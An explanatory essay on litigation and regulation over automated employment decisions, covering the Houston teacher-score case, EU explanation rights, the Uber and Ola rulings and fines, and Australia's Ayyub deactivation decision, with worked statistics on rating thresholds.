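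The district added low scores to its grounds for not renewing a teacher's contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It also judged principals on their progress towards that goal. Education Week (2017) reports that the union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

SAS treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose it even to the district. The district admitted that it didn't audit the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, although he had much more access to the code than a teacher would. The district had also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' scores. The judge called this "house-of-cards fragility". A teacher could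 not verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

Texas law gave teachers a hearing, a representative, and the right to cross-examine witnesses and present their own evidence. The judge still let their due process claim go forward, because a public employer has to explain its reasons in enough detail for the employee to show an error, and none of these procedures gave teachers a way to find one.

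The judge relied on a 1982 case in which a federal agency dismissed two air traffic controllers after drug tests, and their urine samples were then destroyed. The controllers received a description of the laboratory's methods and cross-examined its director, but they couldn't have the samples retested, and the appeals court overturned the dismissals. He thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug testing is an established method, while experts disagreed about whether the software measured good teaching.

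The district argued that it could not force SAS to give up its secrets. The judge agreed, but said it could stop using secret scores to end people's employment. This makes the employer that chose the product bear the consequences of its secrecy. The district also argued that a score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The judge wrote that, given the district's official policies, it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely ignore it. He seems right about the pressure on hearing officers, but the district had some evidence on its side, because in the three years on record it removed only 20% to 25% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

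The ruling has limits as a precedent. The court only refused to end the case before trial, and the parties settled in October 2017. The teachers' union, the American Federation of Teachers, said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on such scores, because no contractor could meet the court's standard. But the district had already dropped SAS in 2016. Ruth couldn't bring a due process claim, because her employer is private.

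The judge rejected all the teachers' other claims. They had argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers and that the rules were too vague. They also said that the district had pushed supervisors to align their classroom ratings with the software's results. The judge did not decide whether this had happened, but held that it would not have denied the teachers equal protection. If it did happen, the supervisors' ratings were not independent support for the software's scores.

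### Explanations and trade secrets in Europe

Private companies in the EU have a duty to explain automated decisions, which Ruth's employer in the United States does not have. The leading case so far, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns a mobile phone contract rather than employment. An operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had scored her, how it had reached the result. The company told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

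An Austrian court held in October 2019 that a company had not given a woman enough information about how it had scored her. The company provided nothing more, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the company had done enough. She sued again, and the next court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data led to the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of other scores from the surrounding year, so that she could check the company's answer.

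The EU Court held that a person subject to an automated decision has a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. It can't do this by handing over an algorithm or describing every step, since most people would not understand either. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

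For Ruth, an explanation of that kind might be that she would have passed with 85 parcels an hour instead of 78. The company could give her this short, useful answer without revealing the weights. It would not show whether the scanner had counted her parcels correctly, but another part of the same provision gives her access to the data, which the Court said she could use to check its accuracy.

The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must now give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A worker could still lose at that stage, but the company cannot simply refuse. The Houston judge left the secrets alone and questioned the use of the scores, whereas the EU Court allowed the use of the score to continue.

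The right to this explanation covers only automated decisions under Article 22, which is why drivers seeking access to data from Uber and Ola had to argue about whether people or software had made the decisions. Enforcing the right is also slow. The EU Court ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian judgment in the customer's favour.

### Credit-reporting law and Eightfold

American job applicants are trying to get some of the same information through the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law governing companies that compile reports about people for lenders, landlords and employers. On 20 January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed a proposed class action in California against Eightfold AI, whose hiring software is used by employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), the plaintiffs allege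 that Eightfold secretly scored applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success, and that employers often discarded low scorers' applications before anyone read them.

The applicants argue that the AI screening company's scores and profiles are consumer reports and, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) points out, don't allege discrimination. If they are right, employers would have to tell applicants about a report, get their permission and normally give them a copy before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute errors. This approach suits a secret score because applicants can demand the report without proving what the software does.

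An employer that rejects someone because of a report has to send a notice stating that the reporting company did not make the decision and can't supply the specific reasons for it. The notice would not necessarily explain the decision. An applicant might learn that she scored 2 and that her profile listed the wrong degree, and still not know why the employer wanted a 3.

Eightfold denies the claims. According to Jacobs, in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, the company told Reuters that it doesn't scrape social media and uses only information from candidates and its customers. *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, a TechTarget opinion piece, argues that a company doesn't become a credit bureau by selling software in which employers store and analyse their own applicants' details. That objection is serious if Eightfold's account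 is accurate, but much weaker if the company added outside information to what applicants submitted, as the plaintiffs claim.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2024 that supported the plaintiffs' reading, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, FindLaw reports. Eightfold moved the case to federal court on 2 March 2026, according to AI CERTs, which lists 20 April as the deadline for a motion to dismiss and 4 June as the date of the first case management conference. On 1 October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the case as a test of whether scoring tools fall under the statute. Even if the plaintiffs win, the statute would be of little use against an employer that scores people with its own software and its own data.

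### The employers' reply

Employers can argue that most software is easier to explain than these cases make it look. Ruth could check a dated list of missed shifts in five minutes. A supervisor who thinks she has "a poor attitude" may be unable to say when he formed that view, and may remember different incidents by trial. People also misreport their own reasons, as some participants in the University of Washington hiring experiment did.

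Courts also accept fairly vague human judgments. In 2014 the Fifth Circuit allowed a Texas agency to prefer one candidate partly because his rival had a weaker interview, holding that an employer may rely on a subjective assessment. An employer could reasonably ask why a logged software score should face a stricter test. *Alvarado* is a partial answer, because the court there required facts to support scores given by people too. Software that applies a simple rule and keeps a good log should meet that requirement more easily than most interviewers would.

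When nobody can explain how the software produced a score, employers can instead show that the score works. Suppose inspectors check the work of 400 packers without knowing their scores, and the packers with low scores turn out to be much worse. The company then has evidence that a low score usually means poor work. Courts treat drug tests similarly, accepting the results even though few managers could explain the chemistry.

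Several courts have accepted this kind of argument about teachers, and the Houston judge followed them when he rejected the claim that the scores were irrational. The teachers' own expert had agreed that the scores correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness meant a teacher's effect on test results. In another case, a Tennessee judge upheld ratings with a 68% confidence level, reasoning that a civil trial requires only 51%. That comparison is mistaken because a 68% confidence level is not a 68% chance that a particular teacher's rating is right. That chance also depends on how many teachers really are ineffective, as with the delivery company's fraud flags.

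More importantly, a validation study can't show that the company scored Ruth correctly. The Houston judge separated these questions, treating a score as accurate if the software had worked properly on the right data, whether or not the score measured good teaching. Even if a study of 400 packers were excellent, the scanner could still have credited Ruth's parcels to someone else.

The air traffic controllers didn't need to understand the chemistry of their drug tests as long as another laboratory could test the sample. Similarly, a company with an opaque model could keep the version it used, along with the worker's data, and let an independent expert rerun the score under a confidentiality order. That would probably answer most of the Houston judge's concerns about accuracy, provided the expert could also check the source data. It would not give Ruth the explanation that the EU Court requires,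 and the company would have to agree the arrangement with its vendor before buying the software.

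## Whether a person or the software decided in the Uber and Ola cases

When drivers challenged Uber in the Netherlands over closed accounts, the company argued that its software had only flagged suspected fraud and that its staff had made the decision. Houston's school district, by contrast, never claimed that a person had calculated its teachers' scores.

The drivers were mostly British and belonged to the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Worker Info Exchange, a data rights organisation linked to the union, supported them. ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola* explains that the drivers sued Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, in Amsterdam because both companies control their drivers' data from the Netherlands.

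Article 22 restricts only decisions that are solely automated, and the Dutch appeal judges later held that the right to an explanation also applies only to such decisions. If Uber's staff really had made the decisions, the drivers would have neither protection.

### The rulings of March 2021

The Amsterdam District Court decided three cases in March 2021. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber's risk team used software to detect possible fraud, and according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, the company closed an account only after two members of the team had agreed to do so. The court accepted this description and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

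As described, this procedure was stricter than most laws on human review. California's SB 947 requires only one reviewer, and the unanimity rule favours the driver because one employee's doubts are enough to keep the account open. But the court had accepted a description of Uber's normal practice. The drivers' appeal later depended on whether Uber could show that its staff had followed that practice.

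In the second case, drivers wanted more of the data Uber held about them and an explanation of how its systems used it. According to UNLEASH (2021), the court did not accept that Uber's automated dispatch system had a legal or similarly significant effect on the drivers. It did order Uber to reveal the ratings for individual trips without identifying passengers. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that the court rejected both companies' argument that the drivers were abusing their data rights to strengthen the union's bargaining position. An Uber spokesperson told the magazine that the court had confirmed the "meaningful human involvement" in Uber's processes.

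In the third case, Ola's system had deducted money from drivers' earnings. The court classed the deductions as automated decisions, meaning it found that nobody at Ola had taken a real part in them, and ordered the company to explain the logic behind them. As far as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), two legal scholars at Radboud University, could tell, this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, told UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that he knew of no earlier case in which a court had found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

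### The default judgment

In April 2021 the press reported that the same court, in a separate case brought by five British drivers and one Dutch driver, had ordered Uber to reinstate the six after an algorithm dismissed them. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* reported that Abdifatah Abdalla, a London driver, said Uber had accused him of sharing his account after the app detected two sign-in attempts, and had given him no evidence.

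The court declared that the decisions were solely automated. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), it gave Uber a week to reinstate the drivers and ordered it to pay €3,536.89 in costs. The post dates the judgment 14 April, but a law professor's slides on Zwenneblog (2022) date it 24 February, about two weeks before the three rulings above. The earlier date is more likely because Uber's deadline for contesting the judgment passed on 29 March.

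Uber did not appear in the case. A Dutch court normally grants an undefended claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded, without testing the claimant's evidence as it would in a contested case. The finding that software alone had dismissed the six drivers therefore rested on their own unanswered allegation. IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* reports Uber's complaint that the judgment was "automatic and not considered".

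The company also said that it had not known about the case until that week and that it closed no accounts without a person examining the algorithm's decision. Its best argument was that the same court had reached the opposite conclusion in March, after hearing both sides. The default judgment in the six drivers' case is very weak evidence of how Uber made decisions.

### The appeal judgments of April 2023

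The drivers appealed against the three contested rulings, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the appeals together on 4 April 2023, giving a separate judgment in each.

| Case | District Court, March 2021 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, access to data | Found no significant automated decision in the dispatch system; ordered Uber to disclose trip ratings | Granted most requests about the matching of drivers with passengers and the setting of fares; refused one driver's request |
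| Uber, closed accounts | Accepted that two employees had decided | Found the human review largely symbolic and the decisions solely automated |
| Ola | Found that the deductions were automated and ordered an explanation | Granted most of the information requested, including about fraud scores |

In the case about closed accounts, Uber told the appeal court that one or more members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after the software signalled possible fraud. *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, mentions two team members and internal protocols. Uber had notified the drivers that it had found them in breach of its terms through fraud. Nobody from the company had spoken to them or given them a chance to tell their side.

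The court found that Uber had not shown that the Kraków team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", but it did not find that Uber had invented the team. The translation is the one quoted by Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, one of whose members advised the drivers' lawyer on the case.

Uber gave no examples or figures of cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently. Such cases would have shown that a driver could change the result. Without them, the court could not tell whether the people working in Kraków had any influence on drivers losing their accounts.

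WageIndicator's *April 2023* contradicts itself about this judgment. Its summary of the court's reasoning includes the finding that the review was symbolic, but its summary of the ruling states that every case involved meaningful human intervention. The second statement matches the District Court's decision and is probably left over from it. Fountain Court, the union and *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), from Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, all report that the appeal court rejected Uber's reliance on human reviewers.

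The drivers in this case had asked for information, so the finding in their favour entitled them to information but did not restore their accounts. The court ordered Uber to give them the personal data behind its decisions, in a form that would let them check whether the data was accurate and whether Uber had used it lawfully.

#### Who had to prove it

Uber could object that the drivers, as claimants, should have had to prove that nobody had reviewed their cases, since Dutch civil procedure normally places the burden of proof on the party that relies on a fact. But the GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's main principles. Slides on Zwenneblog (2023) include the question of whether the Court of Appeal partly reversed the burden of proof in its judgment on access to Uber's data.

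Putting the burden of proof on the company makes practical sense because a driver in London can't know what someone in Kraków opened before closing his account, but Uber can produce the log. If the driver had to prove that no review took place, a company could defeat most claims by describing its procedure and disclosing nothing about how staff followed it. California's SB 947 also puts most of the burden on the employer.

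Requiring evidence from the company may sometimes be unfair. A small employer whose manager studied the file but made no notes could lose to a worker who alleges that the manager never studied it. Uber was a large company with a specialised team that worked to protocols, so it could reasonably have been expected to have records.

#### Access to Uber's data

WageIndicator's *April 2023*, an entry on the access case, describes requests about "batched matching" (Uber's system for pairing groups of waiting passengers with nearby drivers), "upfront pricing" (which calculates a fare before the trip starts) and drivers' average ratings. The court gave Uber a month to comply, with a penalty if it did not.

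In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note on all three judgments, Metikoš (2023) reports that the court required companies to disclose the factors they had considered and the weight of each "at an aggregate level". In the Ola judgment, the court added that the information had to be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision.

Suppose Uber closes a driver's account because of unusual trips. To meet this standard, Uber might tell him that the software gave most weight to detours, some to cancelled trips and a little to complaints, and that it counted fourteen detours by him in a month. He could look up those trips and perhaps find that a road had been closed. Uber would not have to give him the code or the exact formula.

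In all three judgments, the court ruled against the drivers on an important point of law, holding that they had a right to this kind of explanation only if the decision was solely automated. It compared the Dutch text of the GDPR with the English and French versions and relied on the regulators' guidelines. Metikoš calls the provision a hard case but thinks the words "at least in those cases" can also be read as extending the right to other automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority had granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

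The narrow reading gives companies a strong incentive to claim that someone reviewed the decision. If a reviewer seriously considered a fraud flag but mostly trusted it, the driver may never learn how the software produced the flag that determined the result. The EU Court's SCHUFA ruling, eight months later, may help in some of these cases, since a score can itself count as the decision if others draw strongly on it.

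### Trade secrets and the €584,000 penalty

Uber and Ola both argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help drivers evade their fraud checks. The concern about evasion is serious, because a driver who learns that the software looks for detours of more than three kilometres can take two-kilometre detours instead.

Dutch law lets a company refuse access to data when refusal is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The court rejected the companies' trade-secret argument in all three cases because they wanted to withhold everything, when a partial explanation could have protected their secrets. It also weighed how unexplained dismissals and penalties affected workers, according to Fountain Court. The EU Court took a comparable approach to trade secrets two years later in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

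The argument also fitted badly with Uber's claim that its staff had made the decisions. If a reviewer in Kraków had closed an account because the driver took fourteen needless detours, Uber could have given that reason without describing its software. Uber could truthfully answer that the reviewer's evidence came from the software and that listing it would show fraudsters what the software detects, but that answer would suggest that the reviewer had looked at little else.

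Uber still did not give two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, a satisfactory explanation. On 5 October 2023 the District Court ruled that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal judgment and owed them €584,000, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. The penalty was €4,000 a day, so this covered 146 days, and the total would keep growing until Uber complied.

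According to the union, Uber had sent the drivers more information about the human review but nothing useful about the automated part of the decision. Uber then argued again that the decisions had not been automated. The judge refused to reopen that question, which the appeal court had settled, or to suspend or cap the penalty. She thought Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model, but she did not find that it was.

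Evidence about the Kraków reviewers might have won Uber the case in the appeal court, but it was no help six months later. The penalty was large for two drivers but small for Uber, which had annual revenue of tens of billions of euros, and that may be why the judge did not cap it.

### The fine of 2026

While the drivers were suing, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber to the French data protection authority in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The authority passed the case to its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam. The complaint led the Dutch authority to fine Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data to the United States.

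The Dutch authority decided on 17 August 2026 to fine Uber €824,990,000 and announced the fine on 21 August. It was the second-largest GDPR fine, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The authority's statement, quoted at length in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026), covers 2018 to 2022. Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. It temporarily suspended a driver's account if it flagged possible fraud or if ratings were too low, and closed the account permanently if ratings stayed low. The authority found that no human assessed these cases and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. It also stated that Uber had since ended the violations.

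The difference between temporary and permanent deactivation affects how this decision relates to the appeal judgment. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention", but for fraud it lists only temporary deactivation. According to Uber, its Kraków team reviewed fraud cases before the company permanently deactivated an account. The fine therefore doesn't show whether this review was real or symbolic, and neither would a successful appeal against the fine.

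| Reason and type of deactivation | What the Dutch authority found for 2018 to 2022 | What Uber has said |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud, temporary | Software acted without a person | Such suspensions were usually brief |
| Suspected fraud, permanent | Not among the decisions it penalised | Staff reviewed each case |
| Low ratings, temporary | Software acted without a person | Its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions |
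| Low ratings, permanent | Software acted without a person | It never automated permanent deactivation |

#### Uber's defence

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says it concerns "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (Vimal, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*). Ending the policies might justify a smaller fine, but it doesn't refute the finding that they were unlawful while Uber used them.

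Uber also says that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and one ground for deactivation, so it leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* notes that the authority has not published a total. A total would help show whether the fine is excessive.

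Uber and the authority disagree about whether anyone looked at the cases of drivers with persistently low ratings before Uber closed their accounts. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports that the company said it "no longer" closed accounts permanently through automation alone, which would imply that it once did. Reuters reports that Uber says it never did. DutchNews may have paraphrased the company loosely. If Uber has review records for the 126 drivers, they would be the obvious evidence to produce on appeal.

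Temporary suspensions raise a harder question. If the software detects strong signs that someone is using a stolen account, waiting several hours for a reviewer could let the thief keep driving passengers. Uber could argue that it had to block the account immediately and that a person could review the case soon afterwards. The authority answers that a suspended driver loses income from the platform at once. A twenty-minute block seems easy to defend, but for a driver who is paying for a car, a two-week block has much the same effect as dismissal followed by reinstatement. Uber's argument is weaker where national law applies the Platform Work Directive, because a human must make decisions to suspend as well as to dismiss.

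The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, which PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* gives as about €44.5 billion. The legal maximum is 4%. Reuters reported on 21 August that Uber would appeal, while PPC Land says that it has already done so. The fine is not final, and courts have annulled or reduced other large GDPR fines. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the regulation had been annulled or was under challenge.

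PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation. A Dutch foundation, WIE International, has brought a collective action over how Uber sets drivers' pay for each trip and allocates trips. It argues that these too are solely automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits. Uber can hardly claim that an employee considers every fare, so that case is more likely to depend on whether one fare or one missed trip affects a driver significantly, and on whether automation is necessary for the contract.

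### What evidence of review would have had to show

Uber's failure in the Court of Appeal shows other employers fairly clearly what records to keep. Suppose Uber's software flags Daniel, a driver in Leeds, because someone signed in to his account from two phones eleven minutes apart. A member of the risk team checks the times and places of both sign-ins and telephones him. Daniel says he dropped his phone and borrowed his brother's. The reviewer asks for the repair receipt, checks that nobody drove on the account between the sign-ins, and restores it.

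If Uber had kept a record of this case, the record would show who the reviewer was, when she started and finished, what she looked at, what Daniel told her and why she disagreed with the software. A list of names with "fraud confirmed" beside each would show only that someone had entered a result.

The company would have to show that the reviewers were capable of judging the cases and free to reject a flag. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority wrote in a 2025 consultation draft that assessors need genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. A job description could establish that authority, but evidence that reviewers used it has to come from the cases themselves.

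An employer should also be able to show how often its reviewers disagreed with the software and with each other. Suppose the software flags 1,000 drivers in a year, 300 of them innocent, and that each reviewer working alone would recognise 40% of the innocent drivers and uphold every flag against a guilty one.

If two reviewers decide separately and either can keep the account open, an innocent driver loses it only when both make a mistake. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so 108 innocent drivers lose their accounts. If the second reviewer sees the first one's conclusion and always agrees, the chance is 60% and 180 lose their accounts. Uber could truthfully describe either arrangement as a unanimous decision by two employees.

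The logs would show the separate reviewers disagreeing with each other in 144 of the 300 innocent cases and the others never disagreeing. The gap would be smaller in practice, because a misleading case is likely to mislead both reviewers. Still, a log of a thousand cases with no split decisions would suggest that the second signature added very little, unless the software was almost always right.

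A low rate of overruling the software would be as ambiguous here as in the delivery company's fraud checks. Uber could have resolved the ambiguity by having experienced investigators examine a random sample of cases without seeing what the software or the original reviewer had concluded. If they had found few mistakes, a low rate would have supported Uber's defence.

Contact with the driver is also useful evidence, because Uber's data didn't include Daniel's borrowed phone, just as the warehouse's data didn't include Ruth's bus route. A company doesn't necessarily have to telephone everyone. It could send the driver the main facts, give him three days to reply and record the reviewer's assessment of his answer. It could suspend the account in the meantime if the risk of fraud justified that.

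Most of this evidence has to exist before a dispute begins. A reviewer who handled hundreds of similar cases is unlikely to remember Daniel's two years later, and a judge would have reason to doubt her if she said she did. Uber could have shown the log to the court in confidence if it feared the details would help fraudsters.

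## Whether missing a rating threshold justifies removal in Australia

The Amsterdam appeal judges ruled that Uber's drivers were entitled to information about why the company had closed their accounts, but did not decide whether the closures were justified. In Australia a platform worker can put that question to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. In April 2026 the Commission ruled on the case of Umair Ayyub, a courier whom Uber Eats had removed because too few of the people who rated him gave him a thumbs up. His case is probably the most direct test so far of whether missing a rating threshold is sufficient reason for a platform to remove a worker.

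### Who can claim

Parliament created the protection against unfair deactivation in 2024 by amending the Fair Work Act. It covers "employee-like" workers, who are legally contractors but resemble employees in some ways. According to HR Legal (2025), a worker must meet at least two of three conditions, which are low bargaining power, low pay, and little control over how, when or where she works. She must also earn less than a threshold, then A$183,100 a year, and have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months, not counting work before 26 August 2024.

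Someone who averages 60 hours of paid work a month, or works three days each week, counts as working regularly. HCAMag's *New gig laws tested* reports that a worker named Elsheikh lost for averaging only about 50 hours a month and just over two days a week. The Commission dismissed another courier's claim on the same requirement in December 2025, according to HCAMag's *Fair Work rejects Uber Eats driver’s unfair deactivation claim*. A courier who delivers only on Friday and Saturday nights could therefore have no protection after years on the app.

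The company must also be a digital labour platform. Business Chamber Queensland's *The human touch* reports that a transcription worker lost her claim because the Commission accepted that staff, not software, allocated the jobs, which left her without protection. Uber also relied on human involvement in Amsterdam, arguing that it took the company's decisions outside Article 22.

### The Deactivation Code

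The Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code, which the Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations made in December 2024, sets out four steps for removing a worker over conduct or capacity.

1. The platform sends a written warning that gives the reason and explains that the worker risks removal. The warning must also tell her that she may get help from someone other than a lawyer, who may be a union delegate or employee.
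2. If the problem continues, or another arises, the platform sends a preliminary deactivation notice. It gives the reason again and tells her that she can respond and ask to discuss it with a representative. The platform may suspend her in the meantime.
3. A "human representative" of the platform must consider her response, and the platform must make whatever further inquiries are reasonably warranted.
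4. The platform decides. It may remove her only for a valid reason that it considers, on reasonable grounds, to be established. It must tell her the result as soon as reasonably practicable, and a final notice must state the reason.

Each notice must contain enough information for a reasonable person in the worker's position to understand it. A platform can skip the warning, but not the later steps, if it reasonably thinks a matter, such as a safety risk or a lost licence, requires immediate suspension.

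According to the Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations' *Explanatory Statement* (2024), the Commission can find a removal unfair only if the platform also failed to comply with the Code. A removal that complies with the Code is therefore not unfair, even if a Commission member would have been more lenient. Removal for serious misconduct is not unfair either, nor is a suspension of up to seven business days on certain grounds. The worker has 21 days to apply unless the Commission allows longer. If she wins, the Commission can order the platform to restore her access and pay her lost earnings.

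The protection also allows platforms to act on ratings without removing a worker. One example in the Minister's statement is giving a worker with poor ratings less preference for particular jobs. This becomes a deactivation only if it leaves the worker effectively unable to work.

### Ayyub v Portier Pacific

Portier Pacific, which trades as Uber Eats, introduced an 85% minimum satisfaction rating in late 2024. HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* reports that the company did not tell Ayyub about the requirement until 21 February 2025. He had worked for Uber since 2018, completing more than 18,000 passenger trips and then over 5,856 deliveries in Canberra. The company had no recorded complaint that he had delivered a defective order. It removed him on 8 July 2025, after a series of automated warnings and a preliminary notice.

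Customers and merchants could give Ayyub a thumbs up or a thumbs down, but only 7.2% of his deliveries were rated. Before the preliminary notice, 20 of his last 100 ratings were negative, nine of them without explanation. Another negative rating came from a merchant who had written "no delivery bag", although Ayyub gave unchallenged evidence that he always used one.

Deputy President Dean ruled for Uber Eats on 15 January 2026. On 10 April a Full Bench, the three-member panel that hears appeals, overturned her decision. It ordered the company to reactivate Ayyub, found that he should also receive lost pay, and told the two sides to confer on the amount.

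The bench found that no human took part in any decision up to and including the preliminary notice. A review team in the Philippines or India then assessed Ayyub's response, but could consider only five matters the company had prescribed. They had to ignore his explanations that parking in Canberra was difficult, that traffic delayed him and that apartment buildings were hard to deliver to. The bench held that the Code's language implies weighing the relevant considerations, a judgment that "would need to be made by a human actor".

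This failure differs from the one in Amsterdam, where Uber could not show that its reviewers had influenced the result. Uber Eats could show that people had read Ayyub's reply, but it had told them in advance which parts counted. *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making* (Ittimani, 2026) quotes the bench's phrase "illogical and arbitrary" after describing how staff disregarded Ayyub's account and focused on the rating. The Transport Workers' Union, which supported him, applies the phrase to the whole rating system (TWU, 2026).

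The ruling doesn't obviously forbid a platform from using software to count ratings or send reminders. The Code mentions a human only when it comes to considering the worker's response. But the bench based its requirement on the wider language of judgment, so a platform that automates everything before that stage is taking a risk.

#### The threshold and how Uber Eats calculated it

The bench also found the threshold unreasonable as applied. Uber Eats had judged couriers partly on ratings they received before they knew about the standard. It also never disclosed its method, which combined a running rating, counted from the date of an educational notification, with a separate requirement of 85% over the last ten rated trips.

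After his final warning, Ayyub's rating for the new period reached 85.7%. The running total still included his earlier ratings and stayed below 85%, so he lost his account even though he had met the target as he would naturally have understood it.

A hypothetical courier's ratings show how hard it is to recover under a running total. She gets 40 ratings after the notification, 30 of them positive, and then receives a final warning. Of her next 28 ratings, 24 (85.7%) are positive, but her running rating is only 54 out of 68, or 79%. She would need another 26 positive ratings in a row to reach 85%, which would take about 360 deliveries if customers rate 7.2% of them. If nobody told her how the total worked, she would probably think she was already safe.

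Two procedural faults also counted against Uber Eats. Its warnings told Ayyub that he could seek support from a person, but not that the person could be a union delegate or employee. The company also decided on 3 June to remove him but didn't tell him until 8 July. The bench noted that the automated system had acted quickly at every earlier stage.

#### The earlier rating decisions

The Full Bench departed from two earlier Commission decisions that had found the 85% threshold reasonable. One may be the case of Rahul Kumar, another courier whom Uber Eats removed over a low rating. According to FairWork Mate's *[2025] FWC 2275* (2025), in August 2025 the Commission was not satisfied that his removal had been consistent with the Code. It could still have found the threshold itself reasonable.

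HCAMag attributes the change mainly to representation. The earlier applicants had represented themselves, whereas Ayyub had a union and counsel, who raised issues that nobody had put to the Commission before. This seems plausible, because a courier who knows only that his rating is 82% is likely to argue that customers were unfair to him. He is unlikely to ask for the formula, or to question what the review team could consider, unless someone tells him that these things matter.

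The ruling leaves open whether a platform may remove people for missing an 85% rating threshold if it announces the standard and the method, counts only ratings given after the announcement, and lets reviewers consider everything. The answer should depend on how much the rating shows about a courier.

### What a rating of 85% can show

Suppose a courier must keep a rating of at least 85%, and 87% of the people who rate her are happy with her. Over 100 rated trips, she would miss the threshold if she got 84 or fewer thumbs up. If each rating is independent, the binomial distribution gives a chance of about 22% that this would happen by luck alone.

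Over ten rated trips, the chance is 38%. She needs nine thumbs up to meet the 85% requirement, because eight is only 80%. This makes the requirement effectively 90% over ten trips.

| Courier's true approval rate | Chance of falling below 85% over 10 rated trips | Chance of falling below 85% over 100 rated trips |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 87% |
| 87% | 38% | 22% |
| 90% | 26% | 4% |
| 95% | 9% | less than 0.1% |

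Ten ratings do little to tell these couriers apart. The courier at 87% fails 38% of the time, and the courier at 80%, who should fail, passes 38% of the time. A hundred ratings do much better, but collecting them takes about 1,400 deliveries if 7.2% of deliveries are rated.

Repeated testing makes this worse for a courier just above the line. Over four separate blocks of 100 rated trips, the courier at 87% has about a 64% chance of falling below 85% at least once. Uber Eats could fairly answer that it doesn't remove anyone for one bad block, because the warnings give people time to recover. But warnings help less if old ratings stay in the total.

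Ayyub's rating probably reflected something about his deliveries rather than luck. A courier with a true thumbs-up rate of 87% would get 20 or more thumbs down out of 100 only about 3% of the time, and one at exactly 85% about 11% of the time. But the rating can't show whether the cause was his work or his territory. If apartment buildings with no parking make customers wait, collecting more ratings will only measure that effect more precisely. Someone has to consider the explanation to tell the two causes apart, and the company had told its reviewers not to.

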